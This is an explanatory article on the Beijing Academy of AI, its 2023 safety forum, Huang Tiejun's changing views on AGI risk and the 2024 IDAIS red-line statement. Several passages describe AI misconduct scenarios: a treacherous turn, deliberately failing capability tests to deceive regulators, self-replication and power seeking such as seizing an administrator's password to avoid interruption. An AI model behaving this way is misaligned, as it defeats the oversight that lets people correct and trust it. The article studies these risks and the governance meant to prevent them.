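# BAAI, Wang Zhongyuan and the AI safety dialogue in Beijing

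## BAAI and the discussion of catastrophic risk at its conference

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 北京智源人工智能研究院) is a state-backed, non-profit research laboratory in Beijing that builds large AI models and releases many of them as open source. It runs an annual conference, nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala" for its famous guests. In June 2023 the conference devoted a full day to the safety of advanced AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened the day by video, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google, closed it. Nine months later BAAI was the local partner for a Beijing meeting where Chinese and Western scientists called for red lines in AI development, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

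Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people; some definitions also require self-awareness. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI, through misuse or loss of control, causes very large-scale harm, up to human extinction. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

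The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a session with that word in its title may be about AI escaping human control, hacking or forbidden content. Chinese regulators in the early 2020s were most concerned with forbidden content, because they wanted to keep AI outputs from disturbing a tightly managed information environment, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

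### Founding, backing and leadership

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology-transfer convention in Beijing, attended by the minister of science and technology and the city's mayor. The Beijing city government and Haidian, one of the city's districts, direct and support it, according to Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Peking University. The Beijing Municipal Government also credits the launch to its science and technology commission and to Haidian. The national science ministry was also involved. It guided the AI action plan that the city published the same day, as Xinhua reported in *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018), and Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) names the ministry and the city as BAAI's supporters.

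The Chinese administrative term for an institute like BAAI is "new-type research and development institution". Beijing had already set up two others, for brain science and quantum information. Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, reported at the launch of BAAI's first talent programme that Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Megvii and Meituan took part in BAAI. The programme was to pick 100 "BAAI scholars" in 2019, from senior scientists to young researchers. According to the city government, BAAI had helped produce more than 1,470 papers within three years.

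BAAI made its name by building very large AI models, before it invited the world's most prominent people worried about AI. Its best-known product is Wudao (悟道), a series of large models. BAAI was among the first organisations in China to develop large language models, soon after OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, according to Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Wudao was for a time the largest model in the world. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) dates that record to 2021, while China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) attributes it to the first version, in 2020.

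BAAI's director (院长, also translated as "president" or "dean") runs the laboratory, and its chairman (理事长) heads the governing council. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, was director from the founding until Wang Zhongyuan took over in February 2024. Zhang Hongjiang was chairman in the early years. The blog Climateer Investing (2024) calls him a founding chairman, and LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), an advance notice of that June's programme, still listed him as chairman. In October 2023, however, Tsinghua AIR (2023), an institute at Tsinghua University, listed him as an adviser to BAAI, which suggests but does not prove that he had stepped down as chairman by then. Huang later became chairman.

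### Before 2023

The idea that very advanced AI might be dangerous had reached BAAI before Altman and Hinton raised it there. On 25 May 2019, half a year after its founding, BAAI led the release of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the lead drafter. Peking University, Tsinghua, two institutes of the academy and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed the text the same day, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). A German journal on data protection reprinted the text that October under BAAI's name, as the *Beijing AI Principles* (2019).

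Seven of the fifteen principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. Most deal with matters any ethics code of that year would contain, such as privacy, fairness, informed consent and jobs. One under research and development, "Control Risks", is about making systems more robust, reliable and controllable. One under governance is about cooperating across borders to avoid a "malicious AI race". The fifteenth, "Long-term Planning", calls for ongoing study of the possible dangers of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, and adds that "strategic designs should be considered" so that AI always remains beneficial.

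BAAI had therefore put its name to a text that mentioned superintelligence four years before the famous conference. The wording is weak, though, and a developer could have signed the whole text without changing anything it was doing. Research "should be encouraged", but the clause doesn't specify by whom or describe what might go wrong. Another principle warns against governance that hinders the proper use of AI.

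The annual conference began the same year. Nearly a year after BAAI's founding, at an opening ceremony covered by Huanqiu, deputy mayor Yin Yong invited the world's universities and companies to come to Beijing for basic research and joint training. Huang described a laboratory organised around talent, with support for scholars who explore freely. Huang had been writing since 2015 about machines that might surpass people, but this was an individual interest that had not yet become a programme.

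In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published a paper on the risks of AGI and technical ways to counter them. According to a Logogram essay, it was one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the subject, but BAAI as an institution has not been a major producer of AI safety research.

### The forum of June 2023

The 2023 conference opened on 9 June in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology quarter. A deputy minister of science and technology and a deputy mayor spoke at the opening, and more than 200 scholars and practitioners took part, some online. According to China Policy, AI risks and ethics were a particular focus. The month before, leading Chinese academics and business figures had joined Western scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

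BAAI held a forum on "AI safety and alignment" on Saturday 10 June, from nine in the morning until Hinton's closing speech in the late afternoon. LongPort's advance notice also listed Zhang Hongjiang; Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China; Xie Minxi (Brian Tse), founder of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI; and Chris Olah, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, as speakers. The topics ranged from safety research on Chinese language models to ways of making large models pursue the "correct" goals. Brian Christian attended for the launch of the Chinese edition of his book *The Alignment Problem*.

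Altman's keynote was mostly about cooperation. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023) reported his prediction that AGI systems would surpass human expertise in almost every domain within the next decade. He granted that most of the world's attention went to the problems of present-day AI and was confident that people would solve those. For AGI, he wanted international norms, drawn up inclusively, with equal guardrails in every country. He also wanted cooperation that would let countries verify that others were developing powerful systems safely. He said scientists could start by sharing what they learned about safety while respecting intellectual property. As a technical approach, he suggested scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. He argued that Chinese researchers had to be part of this effort because alignment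 is so hard that it "requires the best minds from around the world".

Altman's speech was generous, but he risked little by giving it because ChatGPT was not available in China. Bloomberg noted that at the end of May he had clashed with European regulators after saying that OpenAI might leave the European Union if proposed AI laws took effect. He evidently viewed common guardrails in general differently from a particular law that would apply to OpenAI.

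Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who founded the Future of Life Institute, argued that rivals might cooperate because East and West now had the same incentive to keep building AI for its benefits, but not so fast that they lose control. The Wall Street Journal quoted the remark, and Science and Technology Daily picked it up. If a runaway system would hurt everyone, no one gains by building it first. This reasoning is sound, but it only works if every serious developer believes in the danger and expects the others to hold back. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, doubted the second condition. He told the Global Times that global regulation would be hard because some Americans treat AI as a key battleground against China, though cooperation in certain areas might still be possible.

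Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, doubted it for another reason. In his conversation with Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, he said he worried most about the seemingly unconstrained competition between technology companies, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). He said the companies had already declared that they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risk. People might then lose control of their own future, as gorillas lost control of theirs because of humans. Russell did not think AGI had arrived, and he saw large language models as one piece of a puzzle whose final picture nobody knew.

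Yao argued that humans have to solve their own problems before they can think about controlling AI, because the owners of machines may want to change how others behave and can hide that intention inside complex programs. He wanted a consensus and a governance structure now, before AGI exists and an arms race begins. He and Russell agreed on the urgency, but their remedies differ in part. A perfectly obedient machine would ease much of Russell's concern, but it would worsen the problem Yao described if its owners wanted to change how others behave.

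Several speakers thought the deeper problem was ignorance of how the systems work. Russell said that an aircraft engineer can show how a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but nobody can give a similar explanation for a language model. Tegmark proposed mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do, as a way forward. He pointed out that a neuroscientist can record only a few neurons at a time and faces ethical limits, whereas an AI researcher can inspect and alter every neuron and weight in an artificial network. The long-term goal was a system guaranteed to be trustworthy, though he admitted that the field was new and small.

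Hinton's speech, "Two Paths to Intelligence", began with hardware. In ordinary computing the program and the machine are separate, so what a network has learned can survive the loss of any particular machine. Hinton had been studying "mortal computation", in which learning exploits the analog quirks of one physical device and cannot be separated from it. This would use far less energy. Comparing artificial and biological networks led him to think that superintelligence might come much sooner than he had believed.

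Hinton then warned that bad actors will want such systems for manipulating voters and winning wars. He said the systems will become very good at deceiving people and could therefore get them to act. Even without a body, a machine could get a building in Washington invaded by persuading a crowd that they were saving democracy. Hinton saw no way to prevent this. The one "fairly small advantage" he named was that these systems did not evolve, so they may lack the competitive, aggressive goals of hominids. But he knew of no case in which less intelligent things control much more intelligent ones. The lack of examples made him nervous, though he drew no further conclusion from it. He asked the young researchers in the audience to find the answer.

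Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dissented, telling the conference audience that machines were "nowhere near reaching human-level intelligence". Systems trained purely on text lacked any knowledge of the physical world, he argued, while a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He expected that machines would eventually reason and plan by minimising a cost function, a formula that scores how bad an outcome is. Since people would write the formula, he said, they would keep control, and the machines would have no wish to dominate anyone. His argument assumes that people can write a formula that captures what they actually want and get a trained system to pursue it. This is the alignment problem, which Russell and Tegmark were trying to solve.

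BAAI deserves credit for hosting this discussion in Beijing. But in the English-language reports, most of the talk about losing control of AI came from foreign guests, and inviting them does not mean that BAAI shares their views. At the same conference, Huang presented the third generation of Wudao.

### The conferences of 2024 to 2026

The June 2024 conference included a panel on AI safety with Chinese and Western participants, Tegmark again among them. Singer and colleagues report that several of the Chinese panellists responded to his comments by speaking enthusiastically about a possible Chinese AI safety institute. Such institutes are government-backed bodies responsible for reducing AI risks. Britain and the United States had announced the first two in November 2023, and the British one planned to test whether new models could, for example, help a novice launch a cyberattack.

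Singer and colleagues treat the panel as the first sign that China might set up an institute of its own. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it meant. In February 2025 a network of Chinese institutions, including BAAI, presented itself in Paris as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The panel cannot be credited with causing these developments, since several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were seeking the role during those months, and the panellists spoke as experts with no power to found anything. But Chinese experts were now discussing which institution should handle the problem, whereas in 2023 the foreign guests had mostly asked China to care about it.

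City officials, meanwhile, continued to emphasize AI's role in industry. Mayor Yin Yong, who had courted researchers for the city as deputy mayor six years earlier, spoke at the opening of the 2025 conference on 6 June. He described AI as a key technology behind a new round of industrial transformation, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). His speech shows what the city hopes to get from the event, but it is a poor guide to what scientists discuss in the smaller sessions.

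By June 2026 the conference had grown to more than 10,000 visitors on site and over five million online, according to Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum 2026 BAAI Conference the World's Premier AI Summit* (2026), a press release from BAAI. The release lists AI safety as a topic, between embodied intelligence (AI in robots) and education, but names no speaker for a safety session. The equivalent list for 2023 includes Altman, Russell, Yao and Hinton. The release is promotional and may have left out a good forum, but it shows that BAAI chose to advertise mainly world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave) and agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) in 2026.

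Speakers on the main stage still discussed risk. Whitfield Diffie, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of public-key cryptography, was one of the two keynote speakers that Barchart names. He discussed security and trust in a world of AI agents, which also falls under *anquan*, though closer to its sense of "security" than Hinton's speech had been. In a live podcast, Huang and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, discussed the opportunities and dangers of releasing autonomous agents on a large scale, and how human civilisation might coexist with AI.

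Wang Zhongyuan joined a different panel, with researchers from Tsinghua, Xiaomi and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They discussed topics including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. If each round makes the next one faster, people have less time to notice and correct faults, which worries many who fear a loss of control. According to BAAI, the panellists agreed that self-evolving AI "may become a catalyst for future advances". The account of their discussion includes nothing about how to control such a system.

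## Huang Tiejun on the risks of AGI, 2015 to 2026

### The "superbrain" article

In 2015, three years before he became BAAI's first director, Huang Tiejun published an article about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to building one. According to Logogram's summary, he thought engineers could approximate the brain in hardware or in a simulation. He extrapolated from exponential trends in technology and expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

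He had several reasons for thinking they could. Electronic parts can in principle be faster and smaller than neurons. A machine can run indefinitely, and any number of machines can work together. The data that machines learn from keeps accumulating. A machine might also be able to improve itself recursively.

Huang was hopeful, although many people who fear a loss of control start from much the same list. He expected a superbrain to be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity and to help people transcend their physical limits and merge into a grander course of evolution. But a more intelligent machine need not be more generous, and people who have merged into something larger may no longer be in charge of it. Huang conceded that he might be too optimistic and that nobody could yet tell whether people would meet "angels or devils".

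### The 2021 paper

Six years later Huang co-authored a much more worried paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which started from the premise that humanity may face serious dangers once AGI arrives. He was the sixth of seven authors, so the paper is good evidence of what he was willing to sign but weaker evidence of how he would have put it himself. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through a consulting project on AI strategy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues complained that Chinese universities and companies cared more about developing AI than about making AGI secure.

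They traced the danger to three sources. One is that nobody can explain how the models work. If a diagnostic system ran on a neurocomputer, a machine built to work like a brain, doctors could estimate its reliability from statistics, but they could not fully trust its conclusions without knowing which factors it had used. Another is unreliable algorithms and hardware, which they illustrated with ordinary engineering failures. A European rocket was lost because its data had more digits than the hardware could handle, and a wrong assumption in an automated system led to a stock-market crash on Wall Street.

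The remaining source is the "uncontrollability" of a machine's consciousness. Liu and colleagues thought people could control the first version of a self-developing system well enough. But the system might then write the rules for its own evolution, and after repeated self-improvement it would be beyond human understanding.

They proposed assessing these risks by looking at a system's capability, motivation and behaviour. For capability, they borrowed the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human skills as a landscape with water rising over it. The low ground is what computers can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches the skill of designing intelligent systems, after which computers replace people in doing most of the designing. For motivation, they worried about a "treacherous turn", in which a system obeys while it is weak and may stop once it has surpassed people.

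Their discussion of behaviour is the best part of the paper. They compared people and AGI to a principal and an agent, such as an employer and someone hired to act for them. Because an AGI can choose different strategies for different circumstances, people can't reliably predict what it will do later from its good behaviour in early tests. If this is right, developers can't establish that a very capable system is safe just by testing it, and have to learn something about what goes on inside it.

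For the research stage, Liu and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to verify the theory behind AGI and make its models explainable. They also wanted strict control over a system's values. Since the part of the system that holds its values would be too complex to inspect, they proposed adding explicit rules to the part that chooses actions, restricting its permissions and monitoring its conduct over time. If the system drifted from acceptable values, an outside mechanism would interrupt it. They also called for common standards for model design, training methods, datasets and security.

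Once AGI was in use, people would have to guard against deepfakes, design errors and malicious third-party components. Developers would need to choose the system's motives in advance and give it human values. The paper also recommended international cooperation and training more specialists.

Logogram finds the paper confused, above all about consciousness. In one place the word seems to mean the mental structure that lets people learn quickly from few examples, and in another it means whatever leads a machine to escape human control. The text supports this criticism. The authors also use the word when they ask whether a machine would be a legal subject or property, which is a separate question. Much of the danger they attribute to consciousness comes from self-improvement, which a machine with no inner life could also achieve. The Chinese abstract is a little clearer. It uses *zizhu yishi*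 (自主意识), "autonomous consciousness", which suggests that the authors were mainly worried about a machine with a will of its own.

That reading doesn't make their advice on meta-learning, a technique in which a system learns how to learn, consistent. They listed consciousness as a source of risk, yet they recommended meta-learning as a safety measure partly as a way to develop human-like consciousness. They also concluded that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, although meta-learning is meant to help systems learn new things automatically.

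Logogram's other main criticism is that the paper offers no workable way to instil values in a machine. The paper does explain why this is hard. If people tell a machine to make them smile, it could make them happy or stimulate their facial muscles, and a programmer would have to rule out the second method precisely. It calls evolutionary algorithms a "feasible route" around the problem. A computer would generate rules at random, score them with an evaluation function and discard those with low scores. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, could help the machine accumulate values as it solved problems.

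But someone has to write the evaluation function or decide what earns a reward, and to do that well they must already be able to specify human values. The paper doesn't explain how. It then concedes that reproducing the way human values evolved would be extremely difficult and would require emulating a whole brain. Logogram takes this to mean that emulation was the only way to instil values at all. The passage can also be read more narrowly, as a point about copying evolution. That reading would leave reinforcement learning available, but still without its most important part, a way to specify human values.

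### The pause letter and the stronger shield

Around the same time, Huang also endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on alignment. In 2023, according to Logogram, he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

The letter came out on 29 March, and some other Chinese professionals also signed it, according to the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The next day, leading Chinese technology companies announced that they did not want a pause or a slowdown and promised more work on responsible AI instead, China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) reported. Much of the industry around Huang therefore rejected his position.

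Ten weeks later he released the Wudao 3.0 models at BAAI's conference. The release did not break the letter's terms. The largest of the new Aquila language models had 33 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to Synced, less than a fifth as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 had in 2020. Making the models open source is harder to reconcile with the purpose of a pause, because a laboratory can't recall a model once others have downloaded it, and anyone with enough computing power can train it further. Huang defended openness by saying that no single institution or company has a monopoly on large models, and that organisations and countries urgently needed to build the foundations of an intelligent society together.

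He also sounded fairly confident that people could cope. In remarks that Science and Technology Daily reported alongside the conference, he said that managing AI was "a big challenge" but possible. He said that people and AI are both "unpredictable intelligent systems", and that people already have ethics, laws and regulations to keep one another in order.

The comparison works for systems about as capable as a person. Laws restrain people partly because a lawbreaker is usually weaker than the state and has something to lose. Neither is necessarily true of a machine far more intelligent than its supervisors, which is what worried Hinton at the same conference. Huang and his co-authors had also warned in a paper that the relation between people and AGI would differ from that between a human principal and a human agent.

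A month later he told China Daily that large models would become infrastructure for the whole of society, like water, electricity and coal (Cheng, 2023, *Large models to be key infrastructure in future*). He expected the competing developers to move gradually towards cooperation. These expectations are compatible with wanting a six-month pause, but they show that he saw the pause as a brief interruption in a very large build-out.

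Huang kept talking about risk in these years. AI scared him because it learns almost everything and runs thousands of times faster than people. He distinguished sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, which alarm everyone at once, from slow ones, such as pollution from chemical fertilisers, which are hard to measure and easy to ignore. He counted the flood of low-quality text from language models among the slow ones. In March 2024 he signed the Beijing statement on red lines, according to FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

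In mid-2025 an interviewer asked Huang whether advancing AI's capabilities and improving its safety were contradictory aims. The Chinese word for "contradiction", *maodun* (矛盾), literally means "spear-shield", and Huang replied in those terms. He said that people shouldn't blunt a spear because they worry that it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields.

But he had not renounced the pause letter. In the same interview, he credited it for OpenAI not having released GPT-5 yet. Logogram rightly calls this implausible. OpenAI had released several major models since the letter, including o1, its first reasoning model, and many signs suggested that it was holding back the name "GPT-5" for fear that a modest improvement would disappoint people. GPT-5 came out that August.

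Huang can consistently support both the pause and the shields if the pause is temporary. Under the letter's proposal, laboratories would use the six months to develop shared safety protocols, which in Huang's terms means building the shield. But if he meant the remark about the spear as a general rule, it is an argument against the letter. People who stop training at the level of GPT-4 because they fear the next model are leaving the spear less sharp than they could make it. Logogram suggests that a six-month pause interrupts the sharpening without blunting the spear, but that only helps if the pause is short.

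A practical argument for Huang's later emphasis on defences is that a single laboratory can work on them without waiting for anyone. A pause needs all the leading developers to comply, and they didn't all do so after the letter.

The metaphor fits misuse, such as fraud or hacking, better than it fits loss of control, though. A shield protects people from someone else's weapon, but when people lose control of a system, the system itself is the danger. Most of the remedies in the 2021 paper, such as explainable models and constrained values, change how developers build the system, so in Huang's terms they change the spear. They have to be ready before the system becomes too capable to correct, and if they won't be ready in time, someone has to hold capability back.

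Huang himself doubted that safeguards would keep up with AI. He had called for as much investment in responding to AI's risks as in developing it, but wasn't sure this was realistic. If it isn't, the safeguards will lag behind and the argument for a pause will get stronger.

### Forecasts and definitions

Some of Huang's forecasts are now old enough to check. In 2015 he predicted that people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. That forecast is hard to score because "surpass" can mean many things, but by his own later judgement it was roughly right. In 2023 he said that AI already outdid people in some narrow respects, such as the precision of its sensors and the breadth of a language model's general knowledge. By 2026 he considered large models more capable than many humans.

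He was less accurate about how this would happen. In 2015 he expected engineers to approximate the brain, and in 2021 Liu and colleagues still called the neurocomputer a basic route to AGI. They thought that within 20 years researchers might analyse brains in enough detail to design a neurocomputer. The advances came from training large models on huge amounts of data. Huang had mentioned the accumulation of data in 2015, but only as one of several things driving progress.

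From 2015 to 2024, Huang consistently expected AGI around 2045, although his view of the technology that would produce it changed. In 2015 he expected it to run on analog hardware. In 2024 he asked, "What will be left for us to do?", predicting that within 20 years AI would perceive the world as humans do and perform any human function orders of magnitude faster.

In a 2026 interview with the Chinese publication The Intellectual, Huang said that AGI had "already been realized to a certain extent". Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* gives the interview in English. His earlier forecast had put AGI nearly two decades later, but it used a higher threshold. In 2024 he had described a machine that could do everything a person can, only much faster, whereas in 2026 he meant a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as humans do. Such a system could still fall well short of the machine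 he described in 2024.

Huang acknowledged that whether AGI had arrived depended on how it was defined. He said the term dates from the late 1990s, when it assumed self-awareness. In that sense AGI had not arrived, or at least the question remained open. The 2021 paper had also tied AGI to consciousness, so the systems of 2026 would not necessarily have met its definition. In the interview, Huang neither withdrew his old date for machines that can do everything people can nor gave a new one. The interview is therefore good evidence that he changed his definition, but not that he changed his forecast.

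Huang's view of the route to AGI had clearly changed. He now thought the decisive step came in 2018, when OpenAI trained its first GPT model to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or another small unit of data). Training adjusts the model's internal connections when it predicts wrongly and strengthens them when it predicts correctly. The transformer, the network design behind these models, can relate any token in a sequence to any other. In a long novel, for instance, it can connect a clue in one chapter with an event dozens of chapters later.

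Huang argued that this captures the core of intelligence, because every intelligent system, such as an animal deciding whether to flee, uses the past to infer the future. He expected the same method to work for images, video and robot actions, and cited BAAI's Emu3 model as evidence. He also rejected the idea that progress from larger models was ending. In his view, only language data was running out, and developers could still train models on data from scientific experiments and measurements of molecules.

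The new definition makes AGI sound less alarming, because the 2021 paper linked the gravest dangers to a conscious machine. But a system without self-awareness can still be unreliable or impossible to explain, and it might improve itself. Most of the dangers in the paper therefore apply to the kind of AGI that Huang believes already exists.

### Building before understanding

The first danger in the 2021 paper was that people could not explain the models. In 2026 Huang said that understanding the principles behind them was "not necessary". He still saw some use in such understanding, but thought people should not demand it before they build. "I used to think that way myself", he said of that demand, without giving a date for the change. He thought the priority now was engineering and scale, and that later researchers would work out the science.

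Huang compared large models to early aeroplanes, noting that the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was mature. He argued that scientists normally study things that already exist in nature, but someone has to build an artificial intelligence before anyone can study its laws. If developers waited for a complete theory, they might not have AI even in 300 years. He dismissed the view that theory must come first as "bookish".

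He made an earlier version of this argument in a 2025 interview with the Beijing News. He said that science needs the inspiration of genius, whereas technology depends more on material resources and repeated trial and error, according to *News & Updates* (2025) from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab.

This is a convincing account of how people invent things, and language models are a good example. It is also compatible with part of the 2021 paper, since someone can build a system without understanding it and still need to understand it to control it. But Liu and colleagues put explainable models in the research stage, before anyone used AGI, and treated them as a foundation for any formal guarantee of security. Huang now reverses that order, leaving the explanation to future scientists and saying that the lack of one is no reason to stop. In the translated interview, neither he nor the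 interviewer brings up what might go wrong in the meantime.

The aeroplane is a weaker precedent for this than he suggests. The Wrights lacked a full theory of flight, but in 1901 they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of many small model wings. Their most important invention was a way for the pilot to control the machine. A crash endangered only the person on board, and engineers could learn from it before building the next plane. According to the 2021 paper, an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" would by default be catastrophic. After such a failure, there might be no chance to apply what was learned and try again.

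## The Beijing dialogue of March 2024 and its red lines

### The meeting

Nine months after its forum on safety and alignment, BAAI helped run a much smaller, closed meeting. On 10 and 11 March 2024, more than 30 experts met at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing, for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks and agree on a joint statement. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who headed Tsinghua AIR, had convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, also signed the statement from that first meeting, according to FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

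English and Chinese accounts differ over BAAI's role in the meeting. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names the Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI, as host and BAAI as its partner. Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) credits BAAI with initiating the dialogue and names Zhang Hongjiang and Bengio as co-chairs. (Its English version mistranslates BAAI's Chinese short name, Zhiyuan, as "Institute of Wisdom".) The accounts are compatible, since the Safe AI Forum could have brought an existing series to Beijing at BAAI's initiative. Both describe BAAI as an organiser, though each gives more credit to its own side.

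The scientists spent the first day comparing research agendas and discussing how governments might regulate advanced AI, then agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but doesn't name them. The organisers had an interest in reporting a warm reception, and the statement required no action from the officials that day.

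Twenty-four people signed. Three were from BAAI: Huang Tiejun, its chairman; Wang Zhongyuan, who had become director the month before; and Zhang Hongjiang. IDAIS's published list also includes Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Both companies build large language models. Neither man had previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced AI, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Nobody from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta signed.

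### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the premise that AI may threaten humanity "within our lifetimes", through misuse or loss of control. It proposes five red lines, which later meetings could add to.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** Systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and new systems at least as capable as the original. People can switch off a program on one machine, but a program that can spread may survive wherever they miss a copy. If it can also improve itself, it may end up beyond human understanding, as Huang and his co-authors had warned in 2021. The signatories asked for both approval and assistance, so on a literal reading, a system crosses the line if a manager approves an automated process that then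 trains a better model without further human help.

**Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power or access, so a system might seek them even if nobody told it to. An assistant that asks to see its user's calendar gains a little influence for a good reason. It would clearly go too far if it took an administrator's password so that nobody could interrupt it. A harder case is a trading program that earns well and receives more money to manage each month. Whether that is acceptable depends on how "unduly" is interpreted, and the signatories didn't specify who would decide.

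**Assisting weapon development.** No system should "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The signatories needed a word like "substantially" because even a chemistry textbook helps a little. But a regulator can't apply that word without a baseline. A system that adds almost nothing to an expert's knowledge might add a great deal to a novice's, and it might look much less dangerous compared with a search engine than with no help at all.

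**Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to autonomously carry out a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This red line doesn't seem to cover a criminal who has an AI system write malicious code and then runs the attack himself, because the system didn't act autonomously. The signatories didn't specify how large a loss must be to count as "serious".

**Deception.** No system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other lines. This covers a model that can reliably fail tests of its hacking skills on purpose, but not a chatbot that lies about the plot of a film. The deception line only has meaning in relation to the other four, and regulators need it to enforce them. They learn whether a system can hack or copy itself mainly from tests, and the results are worthless if the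 system can fake them. The word "consistently" exempts the occasional fluke, but it also makes the line hard to police, because the better a system is at deceiving its testers, the less evidence of deception they will have.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system is able to do, even if it never does it. This standard is demanding because a model trained to refuse harmful requests may still be able to carry them out, and users can often remove the refusals from an openly released model.

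### How the rules would work

Under the signatories' proposals, a company in Shenzhen that planned to train its largest model yet would first check whether the training run exceeded a threshold of computing power or capability. If it did, the company would have to register the run with the Chinese government, which would then have ways to stop the company from distributing or running the model if it was dangerous.

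Next, the company would have to show convincingly that the model won't cross any of the lines. The regulator wouldn't need to establish that the model is dangerous. The signatories would accept rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In practice the company would depend heavily on experiments, including red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Experiments are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. Huang's 2021 paper had raised a related doubt about relying on early tests.

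Finally, international auditors would examine China's regulations. If these met the global standard, the company could sell its model abroad. If not, it would lose access to foreign markets, however careful it had been itself. This would give the company a reason to lobby its own government for stricter rules, whereas companies more often lobby for looser ones.

The threat of losing foreign markets is weaker against a developer that has a very large home market or keeps its best models for internal use. It also does little about models that anyone can download for free. China and the United States would both have to let outsiders judge their laws. The signatories called for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, but didn't propose a particular body or explain why either country would submit to it.

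### A statement that binds no one

The signatories took on no obligations. AI Safety in China pointed out that Zhipu AI and ByteDance didn't commit to any concrete safety measures. Even explicit promises from AI companies are open to doubt, because the companies keep their voluntary commitments only about 52% of the time, according to research cited in eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The statement sets no numerical threshold for the size of a training run, the losses from a cyberattack or the amount of help with a weapon.

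The signatories called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Later that month, in a roundtable that The Intellectual published on 26 March, Zhang Hongjiang argued for a minimum of 10 or 15 per cent. He noted that makers of equipment for nuclear power plants spend 95 per cent of their research and development budgets on safety, and he thought AI's share should rise because AI might lead to human extinction.

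A laboratory that followed Zhang's advice would spend less than half as much as he had just asked for in the joint statement. Zhang may have named a figure he thought the industry might accept, and "at least" leaves room for more. But if a co-chair of the meeting wouldn't argue for a third on his own, few laboratories were likely to adopt it. He did go further than the statement by calling for safety or security certification of all future AI models. He also supported open-source development, partly because outsiders can examine an open model more easily.

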